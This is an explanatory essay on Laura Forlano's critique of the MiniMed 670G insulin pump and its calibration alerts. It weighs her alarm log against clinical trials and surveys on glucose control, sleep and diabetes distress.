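# Laura Forlano's "The Danger of Intimate Algorithms" and her critique of automated care

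## The 2020 essay and the insulin system it describes

Laura Forlano is a social scientist and design researcher who has type 1 diabetes and writes about living with the machines that treat it. The online magazine Public Books published her essay "The Danger of Intimate Algorithms" in April 2020, when she was an associate professor at the Illinois Institute of Technology's Institute of Design. She is now a professor at Northeastern University in Boston, and she returned to the subject in *Living in an Algorithmic Error* (2026), an article for the *International Journal of Design*.

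The essay is about Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, an insulin pump and glucose sensor with software that automatically changes the wearer's insulin dose, day and night. Forlano uses the term "intimate algorithm" for software like this, which monitors a person's body and acts on it. She credits the system with keeping her alive, but complains that it kept waking her for the data it needed to keep running, and that nobody had required Medtronic to treat the harm from lost sleep as a risk of its product.

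In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells in the pancreas that make insulin, the hormone that lets the body's tissues take glucose from the blood. People with the condition have to take insulin for the rest of their lives. Blood glucose rises if they take too little, and going without insulin is fatal, while too much can lower glucose enough to cause confusion, seizures or coma. The right dose depends on food, exercise, illness and many other factors, and it keeps changing while the person sleeps.

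Automatic insulin delivery is meant to prevent nights like those Forlano had before 2013, when she started wearing a pump and sensor. She often woke drenched in sweat and struggled to reach the orange juice or glucose tablets that would raise her glucose. She described those nights on the podcast The Good Robot, in the episode *Feminism, Disability, and the Politics of Technology with Laura Forlano*, and recalled going to bed hoping that she would not fall into a diabetic coma.

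### How the pump and sensor work together

An insulin pump is worn on the body and delivers insulin under the skin through a small tube. It gives a slow trickle around the clock, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, for meals and to bring down high blood sugar. On an ordinary pump, the user and a clinician program the basal rate in advance. In the 670G's Auto Mode, an algorithm sets it.

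The loop starts with a sensor under the skin, which provides up to 288 glucose readings every 24 hours, or one every five minutes, according to Medtronic's *Getting started with continuous glucose monitoring (CGM)*. A transmitter sends each reading to the pump. According to Medtronic's *About Auto Mode*, the algorithm then adjusts the trickle of insulin to bring the sensor reading towards a target of 120 milligrams of glucose per decilitre (mg/dL), based partly on how much insulin the person has recently needed. The calculation repeats with each new reading. Before exercising, a user can temporarily raise the target to 150 mg/dL, since exercise tends to lower glucose.

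None of this needs any action from the user, but meals do. Insulin under the skin acts more slowly than bread raises blood glucose, so an algorithm that responds only after the sensor shows the rise responds too late. The user therefore estimates the carbohydrates in the meal, enters the number, and has the pump deliver a matching bolus. High readings can also require the user to act, since Auto Mode may recommend a correction bolus when someone enters a fingerstick reading above 150. Engineers and clinicians call this arrangement a hybrid closed loop because only part of the work is automated. Introducing a new consensus definition of a "fully closed loop" in *Diabetes Dialogue*, Isaacs (2026) observed that automated insulin systems still rely on users to announce meals and exercise.

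The user also has to calibrate the sensor, which matters more for the essay. The sensor produces an electrical signal from the fluid between the cells under the skin, not from blood, and the relation between that signal and blood glucose can drift over the days a person wears it. So the user pricks a finger, measures a drop of blood with a separate meter and enters the result, which the system uses to correct the sensor's readings. Medtronic's *Before using Auto Mode* advises doing this when glucose is fairly steady. Glucose in the fluid lags behind glucose in the blood, so the two readings will differ during a steep rise or fall even if the sensor is working properly.

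After a sensor's first day, the minimum is one calibration every 12 hours, and Medtronic calls four a day optimal. A user could meet the minimum without waking at night by calibrating at breakfast and again in the evening. But the system also issues an extra "Calibrate now" alert whenever it detects that the sensor's accuracy requires one, which can happen at any hour. Calibrations also seem to be more frequent on the first day. In a log of alerts from July 2019 that Forlano published, a new sensor set off a "Calibrate now" alert at 11:34 in the morning, after its warm-up, and another at 6:04 in the evening. She noted beside the second alert that each calibration is supposed to last up to six hours. On that schedule, someone who changes a sensor after dinner can expect an alert during the night.

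Auto Mode also prompts for a fingerstick in other situations, such as when insulin delivery has stayed at one extreme for a long time. Forlano's log for July 1 has two such alerts. The first came at 4:15 p.m., after two and a half hours at minimum delivery, and the second at 8:20 p.m., after four hours at maximum. Both included an instruction to enter a blood glucose reading to continue in Auto Mode. If the durations are exact, delivery went from minimum to maximum within about five minutes of the first alert. The check is sensible because if a sensor reads falsely high, the algorithm will keep delivering insulin that the body does not need, and a fingerstick lets the user discover the error.

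A user who ignores these prompts can lose the automation. When the algorithm lacks a reliable reading, the pump switches to Safe Basal, which delivers a small flow of background insulin without responding to the sensor. If nobody fixes the cause within 90 minutes, the pump leaves Auto Mode, according to Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode*. Some alarms also end Auto Mode, including those for high sensor readings and blocked insulin flow. The pump then returns to Manual Mode and delivers background insulin as preprogrammed, and the user may need another fingerstick to resume Auto Mode. A tired person who silences a 3 a.m. alert and goes back to sleep will usually still get insulin, but may soon lose the automatic adjustment that was the reason for choosing this pump over a simpler one.

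### The argument of the essay

Forlano does not dispute that the 670G controls glucose. In a later text about the same device, which she read on The Good Robot, she described her fear of frequent severe lows as a thing of the past. She objects to the system's effect on her sleep. Instead of waking from lows because her body needed sugar, she now woke to alerts because the algorithm needed data. She came to think that the system had also changed the sleep she did get. She was "sleeping like a sensor", as she put it in the 2020 essay, in short stretches that resembled the system's rhythm.

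Forlano says that long sleep deprivation made her anxious, irritable and depressed, and on the podcast she concluded that "the AI system that's keeping me alive is also ruining my life". Months of broken sleep can have these effects. It is harder to tell from her testimony alone how much the pump contributed, because lows had been disrupting her sleep before she had a pump, and diabetes is exhausting to manage with or without alarms. Her account does establish that solving the first problem did not restore her sleep.

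Forlano wrote that device companies, unlike drug companies, do not have to run clinical trials to evaluate side effects before they market a product. Gecan's *AI and Sleepless Nights* (2020), the Institute of Design's notice of the essay, quotes this passage. The claim is too broad for the 670G, since Medtronic did run a clinical trial before the US Food and Drug Administration approved the pump in 2016. But her argument requires only that nobody had to count broken sleep or low mood among the device's risks, and a company can run a trial of blood glucose without examining either.

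Forlano proposes that government require makers of "smart" medical devices to consider the "social, cultural, and psychological impacts" of their inventions more seriously, and to treat them as potential risks. A company would then have to look for effects such as a year of bad sleep, report them and explain why the benefit outweighs them, as it would for an infection at the needle site or an overdose of insulin. This is practicable for psychological effects, because researchers already have questionnaires for mood and wearable monitors for sleep. It is much less clear what cultural effects a regulator would ask a pump maker to measure. When the podcast's hosts asked Forlano what good technology would be like, she said that it is generous and compatible with human life, and compared it to a healthy relationship with friends or family. Designers could work towards that, though a regulator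 could hardly enforce it.

In the notice, Gecan also mentions the essay's three suggestions for promoting agency and equity as algorithmic systems spread through society, but refers readers to Public Books instead of listing them.

Forlano's weakest claim in the essay is that there is "no point in fixing the body at the expense of degrading the ...". By her own account, the device had nearly ended the episodes that used to make her afraid to fall asleep, and she kept using it until 2022. The sentence works better as a protest against counting the benefits to the body but not the harm to the mind. She followed it with a metaphor, "if you cannot sleep, you cannot dream". Dreaming here also means imagining fairer technologies and a fairer society, which suggests that exhaustion makes it harder for people to demand better machines.

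By 2026 Forlano had softened the claim, writing that technologies like hers promise to fix the body but "might be doing so" in a way that harms the mind. She also added a second source of harm, unrelated to sleep. She regards the pump and sensor as part of herself, so when she hates the machine she begins to hate herself. An engineer could remove one cause of the broken nights by building a sensor that never needed calibration, but that would do little for someone who resents depending on a device she cannot take off.

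### Harm without a malfunction

Much of the criticism of algorithms, including criticism on behalf of disabled people, is about systems that misread people. In a report on disability, the AI Now Institute (2019), a research group that studies the social effects of AI, asked how to protect people who fall outside the norms that AI systems reflect and construct. It warned that these systems may miss real differences among people who nominally share a disability. *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*, an essay on the site of MIT's media studies and writing program, describes an airport security system that assumed every traveller's gender matches the sex recorded at birth. The author's did not, which led to a tense moment with a male agent and then an uncomfortable search by a female one. At least part of the remedy in such cases is to build a system that reads people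 correctly.

The 670G's "Calibrate now" alert would still wake Forlano at 3 a.m. even if the pump's sensor were equally accurate for every user, whatever their age, sex or skin. An auditor who compared error rates between groups would find no problem. The harm would show up only if someone measured users' sleep, their mood or the time they spend maintaining the device.

Her 2026 article gives an even plainer example, the alert for low glucose. With the settings she describes, a reading of 80 counts as normal and 79 as too low. The pump isn't malfunctioning when it sounds at 79, but that one-unit difference can determine whether Forlano keeps dreaming or loses several hours of sleep and is exhausted the next day.

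The two kinds of criticism overlap because both trace the problem to designers' assumptions. Forlano writes that the "dominant assumptions" in these devices are often incompatible with a dignified life. Alerts at all hours make sense if designers imagine a user who can wake up, prick a finger, enter a number and fall back asleep, and who doesn't have to teach a class in the morning.

Medtronic's engineers could defend the calibration alerts well. An algorithm that doses insulin from a bad reading can cause the low blood sugar it is meant to prevent, and one interrupted night is much better than a seizure. Forlano can accept this and still reply that the interruptions recur, that the same person bears them every time, and that the company had no duty to add them up. The alerts also differ in kind. A lost sensor signal is an ordinary fault. A calibration alert is harder to classify, since it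 works as Medtronic designed it to, but the sensor's limits make it necessary.

In 2026 Forlano used the work of the communications scholar Mike Ananny to describe this disagreement. Ananny studies why some people see an error where others see only "a system working as intended". Forlano describes her own experience as living in an algorithmic error. As she uses the term, an alert can be part of the error even when the pump, the sensor and the software all work as the manual describes.

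## Forlano's own record of alarms, broken sleep and maintenance

Forlano was taking notes on her devices long before she wore the 670G. In *Data Rituals in Intimate Infrastructures* (2017), an article in the feminist science-studies journal *Catalyst*, she dated the research to March 2011, the month of her diagnosis. She had not chosen the subject, and for a long time she wished it would go away.

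The article opens with Forlano's faulty iPhone. Its alarm clock stopped working one morning, and the day after she tried to repair it, the app that displayed her glucose readings began to screech and crash every few minutes. She calls what had failed "intimate infrastructure", which includes the sensor under her skin, the transmitter, the phone and its operating system, and the supplies and services that keep them working. The infrastructure also includes people. On The Good Robot, she described a December morning in 2021 when a small piece of metal fell off her pump's battery cap and the pump went dead. The company could not deliver a new cap until the next day, and superglue did not work. A diabetes educator who had trained her three years earlier remembered her name, had a spare, and brought it to her at a pharmacy that afternoon.

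Forlano uses "data ritual" to mean the tracking and transmission of data together with the labour and experience around it. She adapted the idea from James Carey, a communications scholar who distinguished sending messages across space from the shared ceremonies that hold a society together. One of her examples is a dinner from before she had a pump. When the pizza arrived, she left the table, pricked her finger in a restroom, repeated her calculations until she trusted them, injected the insulin and returned to friends who had waited while the pizza went cold. The data from that meal would be a glucose reading, a carbohydrate estimate and a dose. In another example, the data hardly matter. Her husband, who could see her readings on his own phone, texted her "BG holding @ 134" while she sat reading in the same room, and she took the message as an act of care.

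In the article's subtitle, Forlano calls her body an "epistemic site", a place where knowledge is produced, like a laboratory. Editors, even at experimental journals, had wanted her to write her body out of the story. She argues for keeping it in because the wearer knows things that no device stores. At 4:11 one morning her monitor read 52 mg/dL, which is very low, and she stood in the kitchen drinking juice to stop the beeping, although she felt fine. By 4:30 the reading was 65. A doctor looking at the stored data would see a low and a recovery, but would not learn that she had felt fine or why she drank the juice.

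The alarm could still have been right, since 65 is low, as Forlano acknowledges. The juice may have caused the rise, and some people with diabetes stop feeling when their blood sugar is low. Her experience adds to the measurement here but could not safely replace it.

### The alarm log of July 2019

Forlano's most useful evidence is a transcript of her pump's Alarm History for July 2019. She counted 286 alerts and alarms and divided them into those about urgent medical issues that needed treatment and those about maintaining the machine.

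| Kind of alert | Number | Share | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent medical issue | 65 | 22.7% | 2.1 |
| Care of the machine | 221 | 77.3% | 7.1 |
| All | 286 | 100% | 9.2 |

The daily rates assume that the count covers all 31 days of July. Forlano describes a 30-day period, which would raise the total rate to 9.5 a day.

The alerts came unevenly, with 13 on July 7. Calibration prompts came at 6:06, 7:11 and 8:16 in the morning, all for a sensor that expired at 8:56. Replacing it brought five more notifications before noon. Under Forlano's categories, only two of the 13 were medical, both for low glucose in the afternoon. Two others arrived in the same minute, so the 286 notifications probably caused somewhat fewer than 286 interruptions.

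It is less clear what the log shows about sleep. The excerpt in the 2026 article comes from two days and has no entries between 10:19 p.m. and 6:06 a.m. Forlano does not say there how many of the 286 alerts came while she was in bed, which is the figure most important to her argument.

Forlano qualifies her own division by adding that the machine's functioning is "of course" an urgent medical issue too. The last alert on July 7 was for a reservoir with 20 units of insulin left. That counts as upkeep, but someone who neglected it long enough would run out of insulin. On the podcast, she described a night in August 2022 when the pump's tube slid under its adhesive tape instead of entering her skin. She went nearly 12 hours without insulin and took almost a week to recover.

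Some of the 65 urgent alerts in the medical category may not have needed treatment. With an earlier sensor, Forlano sometimes found that a fingerstick was 20 to 60 points higher than the reading that had woken her. She doesn't publish the rules she used to sort the list. The 221 are best read as alerts about the machine, many of them necessary, and an engineer cannot tell from that number how many a better design would remove.

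Injecting insulin with a pen also required maintenance. Forlano found the steps so awkward in public bathrooms that she stopped using alcohol swabs and changed the needle once a day instead of at every injection. The pump and sensor let her dose at the table with a few button presses, but they brought different chores.

### Sleep before and after Auto Mode

While using the 670G from 2018 to 2022, Forlano could not sleep through the night "more than a few times a week". She developed what she calls a genuine fear of sleeping. Her sleep was broken even on nights without a calibration alert, so she came to think she was "sleeping like a sensor". Most doctors would accept such nights if severe lows almost stopped, and Forlano accepted them for four years. The evidence for both the improvement in her lows and the harm to her sleep is her own account, so a reader who believes her about the first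 has no good reason to dismiss the second.

Forlano was already losing sleep to alarms before she had Auto Mode, according to her 2017 article. From 2013 she wore a MiniMed 530G pump and a separate Dexcom glucose sensor. The two did not work together, so no algorithm used the Dexcom readings to set her insulin. The sensor still "consistently" interrupted her sleep and her husband's. Some alarms were for real lows, some were for highs after heavy late meals, and some were wrong.

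Forlano's nights were already disturbed before she used the 670G. Her earlier record suggests that much of the trouble comes from wearing any glucose sensor with an alarm, and that the 670G added to it because its algorithm needed fresh calibrations. This weakens her charge against "the AI system" in particular, but it also extends the problem beyond one company's product.

Her notes show that small design changes can matter. In 2016 she switched from Dexcom's separate receiver, which had loud alarms, to an iPhone app with quieter, more adjustable ones. The app buzzed if she had not entered a fingerstick reading for 12 hours. Dexcom later replaced the buzz with a lit screen, which was less intrusive, though in a dark room the light sometimes woke her.

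Forlano presents no measurements of her sleep. Her belief that her sleep had taken on the system's rhythm could be right, since people learn to wake before an expected alarm. To check this, she would have needed to wear a sleep tracker and compare her waking times with the alert log, especially on nights when the pump gave no alerts.

### The low limit, calibration and pizza

Forlano uses small details of the device to show how designers' decisions affect the person wearing it. Her best-known example, the cutoff between a normal reading of 80 and a low one of 79, is weaker than it looks because users can change the cutoff. According to Medtronic's *MiniMed 670G System User Guide*, they can set the low limit anywhere from 50 to 90 mg/dL, with up to eight different limits over the day and night, and these apply in Auto Mode too. Forlano could have chosen a lower limit for the hours when she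 slept so that a reading of 79 would not have woken her.

The numbers don't quite fit the 670G either. Medtronic's *Low sensor settings*, a support page for the pump, gives the limit in steps of five, and the alert sounds when a reading reaches or falls below the limit. With a limit of 80, the alert would therefore sound at 80, and a user couldn't set the limit to 79.

Part of Forlano's example still holds. Medtronic chose the range for the low limit, the default of 90, which produces the most alerts, and an alert at 50 that the user cannot turn off. Lowering the limit also gives the sleeper less warning of a real low. Forlano has also written that waiting for "the next version" is no solution, and the later 780G is evidence for this. MiniMed's *Low settings* gives the same range and steps of five for that model, and the fixed alert is now higher, at 54 or 64 depending on the sensor.

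The calibration alert would have supported Forlano's argument better, because users have far less control over it. They can silence the 670G's sensor alerts, including calibration prompts, for up to 24 hours. But a lapsed calibration still ends Auto Mode after 90 minutes and triggers an alert they cannot silence, so someone who silences the prompts before bed may gain only an hour and a half of sleep.

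Forlano writes that one version of her system "took away certain options", which made pizza more difficult to eat. She doesn't name the options, but the user guide describes a likely one, the Dual Wave bolus, which delivers part of a dose immediately and spreads the rest over a longer period. Medtronic suggests it for meals high in both carbohydrate and fat, which can take longer to digest. The pump offers it in Manual Mode but delivers only a single immediate dose in Auto Mode, so a user who wanted the Dual Wave bolus would have to give up the automation temporarily.

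Medtronic may have had a good reason for its decision, since the algorithm would otherwise have to work around hours of extra insulin that the user had scheduled in advance. Forlano is concerned with who made the decision. She wants the people who live with such devices to lead their development, though she grants that participation alone does not fix an AI system.

### Fixers, disabled machines and "microviolence"

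In her 2026 article, Forlano draws general lessons from the record, starting with "there is no such thing as 'automated'". She also writes that disabled people are the fixers of their machines. Taken literally, the first statement is false of the 670G, which automatically adjusted her background insulin day and night and took over most of the dosing between meals. But the automation depended on her to supply the algorithm with good data.

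People do this sort of work for much simpler technology too. *Cyborg Maintenance*, an article in *Disability Studies Quarterly*, is about the hidden work of people who rely on wheelchairs, prosthetics, medication and other everyday technologies. The work for the 670G differs mainly in its timing, because the device, unlike a wheelchair, can sound an alarm at 3 a.m.

Forlano also claims that machines themselves can be disabled. Her 2023 article for the magazine *Interactions*, *Living Intimately with Machines*, has the subtitle "Can AI Be Disabled?" In the abstract of a talk based on it, she asked how the world might be different if people understood both themselves and their technologies to be disabled. Her answer to the subtitle's question appears in the headline of Northeastern University's notice of the article, *Reframing disability as 'a property of both humans and machines'*. Her phrase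 "disabled cyborg" describes a person and a machine that both need care, whereas companies usually present the body as broken and the machine as the repair.

Forlano uses "disabled" in two senses. She draws on the social model of disability, in which social structures disable people by excluding and oppressing them, but an insulin pump can't be oppressed. When she lists the machine's "flaws and failures, gaps and glitches", she means defects, and advocates of the social model were trying to get away from the idea that disability is a defect. She could answer that the term applies to the body and the device together, and leaves open which of them an error belongs to. Read that way, it is a reasonable description of her nights and doesn't imply that anyone can wrong a pump.

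McNamee's *Embracing Ava* (2026), an essay published in the health humanities journal *Synapsis* in April, quotes Forlano's suggestion that humans and machines might both be "imperfect, unsolvable, and, yes, even, disabled". While Forlano's cyborg is a human who becomes more like a machine, McNamee imagines the reverse, a conscious AI in a world built for human bodies, at the mercy of people who value it only for its labour. McNamee bases this AI on Ava, the robot in the film *Ex Machina* who escapes and passes as human.

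McNamee acknowledges that such a mind is speculative. Forlano calls machines disabled because they fail, whereas McNamee fears that AI will come to look more disabled as it improves. Forlano's evidence about a pump has no bearing on whether a machine could have experiences.

Forlano's argument that errors build up over time into a slow, everyday "microviolence", a term she credits to Anna Vallgårda, rests more directly on the log. No single alert on July 7 did her much harm. But if July 2019 was typical, as she says it was, four years with the 670G would have brought about 10,400 maintenance alerts. Anyone who judged the alerts one at a time would miss that. The total doesn't show how harm grows, though. Some users may become more exhausted each month, while others may get used to the noise and start ignoring it, which would be less stressful but more dangerous.

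Forlano has also performed the log, reading alerts aloud for four and a half minutes in the voice of an enthusiastic AI agent. She and the textile artist Sasha de Koninck have been turning the same data into a knitted blanket with the words "Calibrate Now" and "Alert on Low". These works give an audience some sense of how repetitive the alerts are, but they are not additional evidence of harm.

### What one careful user can show

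Forlano's method is autoethnography, research in which the evidence is the researcher's own recorded experience. She told The Good Robot that she means her stories as research about people living with technological systems, not as confession. Her records are better than memory alone because the alarm log came straight from the device and she wrote field notes between 2018 and 2025. Some notes began as one-sentence emails to herself after the pump had woken her, which she expanded the next day or when she next sat down to write.

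Her record also covers an unusually long period. *Can Computing Systems Eventually Disappear?* (2026), a study that tracked patients' use of diabetes technology, notes that much research covers adoption or a limited period of use and does not follow how the same users' interpretations change across generations of devices. Forlano's writing covers insulin pens, the 530G with a Dexcom sensor, and the 670G. Without that history, a reader of the 2020 essay could assume the alarms began with Auto Mode.

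One well-documented case is enough to prove that a harm can happen. If a pump works as its maker intended and its owner still has to get up at night to calibrate it, the design permits that harm. Forlano's notes also help explain how the harm arises, from the lapsed calibration to the tired teacher the next day. They cannot show how many other users are affected, or how badly.

Forlano is not a typical user either. In 2017 she listed her advantages, which included tenure, health insurance, money for supplies, a partner who took good care of her and a home five minutes' walk from her endocrinologist. People without these would probably find a failing device harder to live with. On the other hand, she had spent years studying technological systems and felt a duty to document this one, which may have made its alarms harder to forget. Surveys can give a better idea of how common such experiences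 are. In one reported by the diabetes magazine Desang, 58% of respondents said that alerts frequently or always drew their attention to abnormal glucose they hadn't noticed. Alerts were also a big source of stress.

### From an insulin pump to AI in general

Forlano calls her devices "canaries in the coal mine" because she thinks they give everyone else an early warning of assumptions and priorities that designers have already put into practice. She asks readers who is doing the labour for the AI systems they use.

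Forlano's record is a good guide to what to look for in other systems, because some of the problems that troubled her also occur there. Any company that controls its product's software can withdraw an option that its customers relied on. Many automated systems need people to supply or correct their data, and any system with a cut-off can treat two nearly identical cases very differently.

Other causes are particular to the pump. A drifting sensor caused the calibration alerts, and they came at night because the body needs insulin then too. A chatbot has neither problem, and a person who is tired of it can usually close it. Forlano doubts that refusal is so easy, because companies are eager to add AI to every product. She has a point about work and public services, where people may have little choice. Even there, an unwanted AI feature in an office program is very different from a machine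 that replaces an organ's function. Someone would have to log the office program's unpaid upkeep separately, because a tally of insulin-pump alarms can't measure it.

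## What trials and other users' experience show

The main trial of the 670G supports Forlano's concession that the pump reduces low blood sugar. Satish Garg and colleagues published it in 2017, after 94 adults and 30 adolescents had used the system for three months. They had no comparison group, so they could only compare participants' results during the trial with their results before it. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* gives the average results.

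| Measure | Adults before | Adults on the 670G | Adolescents before | Adolescents on the 670G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL | 68.8% | 73.8% | 60.4% | 67.2% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 6.4% | 3.4% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 24.8% | 22.8% | 35.3% | 30.0% |
| HbA1c | 7.3% | 6.8% | 7.7% | 7.1% |

HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. The adults spent 43 fewer minutes a day with glucose below 70 mg/dL, a drop of almost half. Nobody had a severe low or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by too little insulin. *Closed-loop for type 1 diabetes*, an introduction for general doctors, mentions four serious adverse events, none related to the device. It also notes that the lack of a control group limits any claim about how well the system works. People in a trial get training and attention that might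 improve their glucose on any pump.

The outcomes in the table and the adverse events all concern glucose or physical safety. A doctor reading them would not learn how often the pump's alarms went off at night or how its wearers slept.

Better evidence on glucose came much later. In *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, Jendle, Garg and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 people to six months of injections or of automated delivery with the 670G or the 770G, which uses the same algorithm. Among those who began with an HbA1c above 8%, the average fell from 9.1% to 7.7% with the pump and from 8.9% to 8.2% with injections. Among the rest, pump users spent over an hour less per day with glucose below 70 mg/dL than people on injections did.

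Medtronic employees co-wrote the report of this trial, and participants rated only their satisfaction with their treatment. The questionnaire covered convenience, flexibility and willingness to continue, so someone whose pump woke her every night could have reported it only as a lower score. Six of the 129 people assigned to the pump withdrew because of the burden, as did three of the 123 on injections, too few to draw a conclusion. The researchers recommended setting the low alert at 70, while the alert in Forlano's example is set at about 80 and would sound more often.

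### Who stopped using Auto Mode

Outside trials, many people gave up the automation. Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019), in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, followed 79 people aged 9 to 61 who started the 670G at Stanford. Almost all got Auto Mode running in the first week. At least 28% had stopped using it by three months, and 33% (26 people) had stopped by one year. Sixteen of the 26 blamed sensor problems. Three had trouble getting supplies, three feared low blood sugar, two preferred injections and two stopped because of sports.

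Other clinics saw similar results. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020) reports that 30% of the children and young adults in one study had stopped using the system within six months. The nurse and researcher Cari Berget pointed to the "perceived high workload required". The Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019) describes a study in which nearly a fifth of first-time users gave up the pump, mainly because they struggled to meet its technical demands.

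These figures are only indirect evidence about trust. Only three of Lal's 26 cited fear of low blood sugar, the reason closest to distrust of the algorithm. Most of the others seem to have tired of dealing with the sensor, though a person who keeps getting bad readings also has reason to doubt the doses based on them.

People who might have benefited most also seem to have used the automation less. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, a review, cites early studies in which a higher HbA1c at the start predicted less use of the algorithm, possibly because keeping it going felt like too much extra work. It also cites a demographically diverse group of adults in which 31% of users never turned on the closed loop. Even Forlano found the 670G exhausting, despite the advantages she listed in 2017.

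Forlano also kept wearing the 670G for four years. If she kept Auto Mode on, she would count as a success in any study of who stopped, so a survey of people who continued is especially useful. In *Real-world, patient-reported and clinic data from individuals with type 1 diabetes* (2021), 132 people started Auto Mode, and 80 were still using the system and answering questionnaires a year later. More than half of the 80 reported that alarms interrupted their sleep, and 40% disliked the frequent exits from Auto Mode, yet their fear of low blood sugar had fallen. Forlano describes the same combination of less fear and worse sleep, which appears to have been common among people who stayed with the 670G.

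The glucose benefit was less certain. Among the 27 people in that study with complete sensor data, time in the target range rose from 66% to 74% at six months, then fell to 68% at twelve months.

### Sleep with the automation on and off

Forlano was already losing sleep to a glucose sensor before she had Auto Mode, so her record can't show how much the automation added. Chakrabarti, Trawley and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Effects on Glycemia during Sleep and Sleep Quality*, separated the effect of the automation from that of the sensor. Their participants, all aged 60 or over, used the 670G both with the automation and as an ordinary pump with a sensor, in random order. At the end of each stage, they wore a movement tracker and kept a sleep diary for 14 days.

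AJMC's *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Has Glycemic Benefits During Sleep, but Sleep Quality Deteriorates* (2022) reports on 30 people who slept with automated insulin delivery on and off. They had 18 episodes of low glucose during sleep with it on and 43 with it off. But they rated their sleep as worse in their diaries when it was on, and tracker data also showed worse sleep, though the difference was small. Sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed that a person spends asleep, was 2.9 percentage points lower, or about 14 minutes over eight hours in bed. A standard questionnaire on sleep quality showed no difference.

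Forlano would recognise how the alarms changed. Alarms for low glucose fell by almost half, but the total number of alarms during sleep rose by 30%, so other alarms must have increased by more than 30%. Briskin, in *How Can Automated Insulin Delivery Affect Your Sleep?*, presumed that the extra alarms were for high glucose. Calibration prompts and exits from Auto Mode could also account for some of them.

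The researchers called it "clinically reassuring" that sleep quality "did not markedly deteriorate". That is fair for the group as a whole, but it doesn't rule out nights like Forlano's. One or two of the 30 participants could have slept very badly without changing the average much, and two weeks of recording can't measure the effects of four years of interruptions. Nearly half of the participants slept inadequately before the trial began, and none was under 60. The trial did show that turning on the automation made sleep slightly worse for these users but made their nights safer.

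### Alarms and distress with newer systems

Reviewers are more optimistic about automated insulin delivery as a whole. *Closed-loop therapy*, a 2025 review, says it reduces fear of low blood sugar and could improve sleep. But alarms remain a problem. In *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts*, Everett, Shaw and colleagues (2026) surveyed 838 adults with type 1 diabetes in 2024 and 2025, years after Forlano gave up the 670G. Of those using automated systems, 49% had alarms several times a day, compared with 32% of those who wore only a glucose sensor. About a third of the automated group found alarms often or always disruptive, compared with about a fifth of the sensor-only group.

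The comparison with people who wore a pump and a sensor but did not regularly use automation is more revealing. They reported fewer alarms than the automated group, with 35% having them several times a day, but 30% found alarms often or always disruptive, about the same as in the automated group. Much of the annoyance may therefore come from wearing two devices that can both sound, whether or not an algorithm connects them. This group had only 79 people, so the comparison is rough.

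More than a third of the automated group often or always ignored their alarms, compared with a fifth of those with only a sensor. Yet 60% said that alarms were often or always helpful. People can trust a warning system in general and still sleep through or silence an important warning. Men and women reported about the same frequency of alarms, but men were less likely to find them disruptive.

The survey can't show whether Forlano's nine alerts a day were unusual, because its highest answer option was "several times a day". Only 18% of the people invited responded, and those most irritated by alarms may have been the most likely to respond.

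Researchers have studied distress more thoroughly than sleep. Diabetes distress is the emotional burden of managing the condition every day, and is distinct from depression. For the *2026 EASD evidence-based clinical practice guideline for assessing and managing diabetes distress*, European specialists relied on five randomised trials with 615 adults. Automated insulin delivery reduced distress by 0.15 of a standard deviation, a small effect, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.33 to an increase of 0.02. The specialists still conditionally recommended it. *Interventions to reduce diabetes-related distress among adults*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reported the same figure and found no sign that the effect depended on how distressed people were at the start or how long the trial lasted.

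Results tend to look better in studies without random assignment. Hadj-Abo, Gusy and Fleischhauer (2026), in *Comparison of AID users and non-users regarding glycemic control and diabetes distress*, found less distress among 80 German users of automated systems than among 89 non-users. The differences were largest in feelings of powerlessness and in disappointment with their own management of the disease. But the users were better educated, and the researchers recruited partly through a Berlin group for people who build their own systems, whose members are likely to be enthusiasts.

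Adults who switched to a newer pump in *Transitioning to Omnipod 5®* (2026) also reported less distress and less fear of low blood sugar, but their scores for general well-being did not change significantly. The evidence for younger people is more limited. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 11 trials, found that the systems clearly improved glucose control, especially at night, but that their effect on quality of life was unclear.

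These systems probably make life with diabetes a little less distressing on average. Forlano's claim that hers was "ruining" her life is compatible with a small average benefit, which can include some people who are much better off and others who are worse off. Nobody has shown how many people are worse off.

### Looking after the loop

Interviews give a better idea of what the work involves. Instead of using a company's automated system, some people with diabetes connect a pump and a sensor themselves and run open-source software on a phone, a practice they call looping. Danish loopers have described having to keep the connection between body and system stable, and also studying their data to modify the loop. Forlano could not do this second job on a closed commercial device, and some people may find it satisfying as well as work.

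Wiedemann's *Being on standby* draws mainly on interviews with two German loopers, whom she calls Olivia and Tomas. Wiedemann argues that patients are shifting from caring for their bodies to caring for technical devices, and that they must always be ready to repair, recharge or reconnect something. Tomas said that setting up the loop practically required taking a holiday. Wiedemann's account is very close to Forlano's view that disabled people are the fixers of their machines.

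Yet both loopers slept better. Olivia's sensor used to wake her to eat sugar, but once the loop kept her glucose in range, she could sleep through the night. An automated system can evidently require maintenance and still improve sleep if it prevents more alarms than it creates. Wiedemann acknowledges that loopers are an extreme case, with unusual technical skill and time to spare.

*Automating Health* (Brantly, 2023), a US dissertation, examines how the American Diabetes Association and the do-it-yourself community discuss the risks of automation. Brantly argues that devices meant to free people from the demands of diabetes can also burden and confine them. The dissertation opens with a failure of Dexcom's servers in late 2019. The parents of a ten-year-old boy relied on alerts sent to their phones so that they could sleep, but that night no alert came. In the morning they found him in distress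 with critically low blood sugar. Forlano suffered from too many alerts, but a designer who reduces them at night has to avoid putting users like this boy in more danger.

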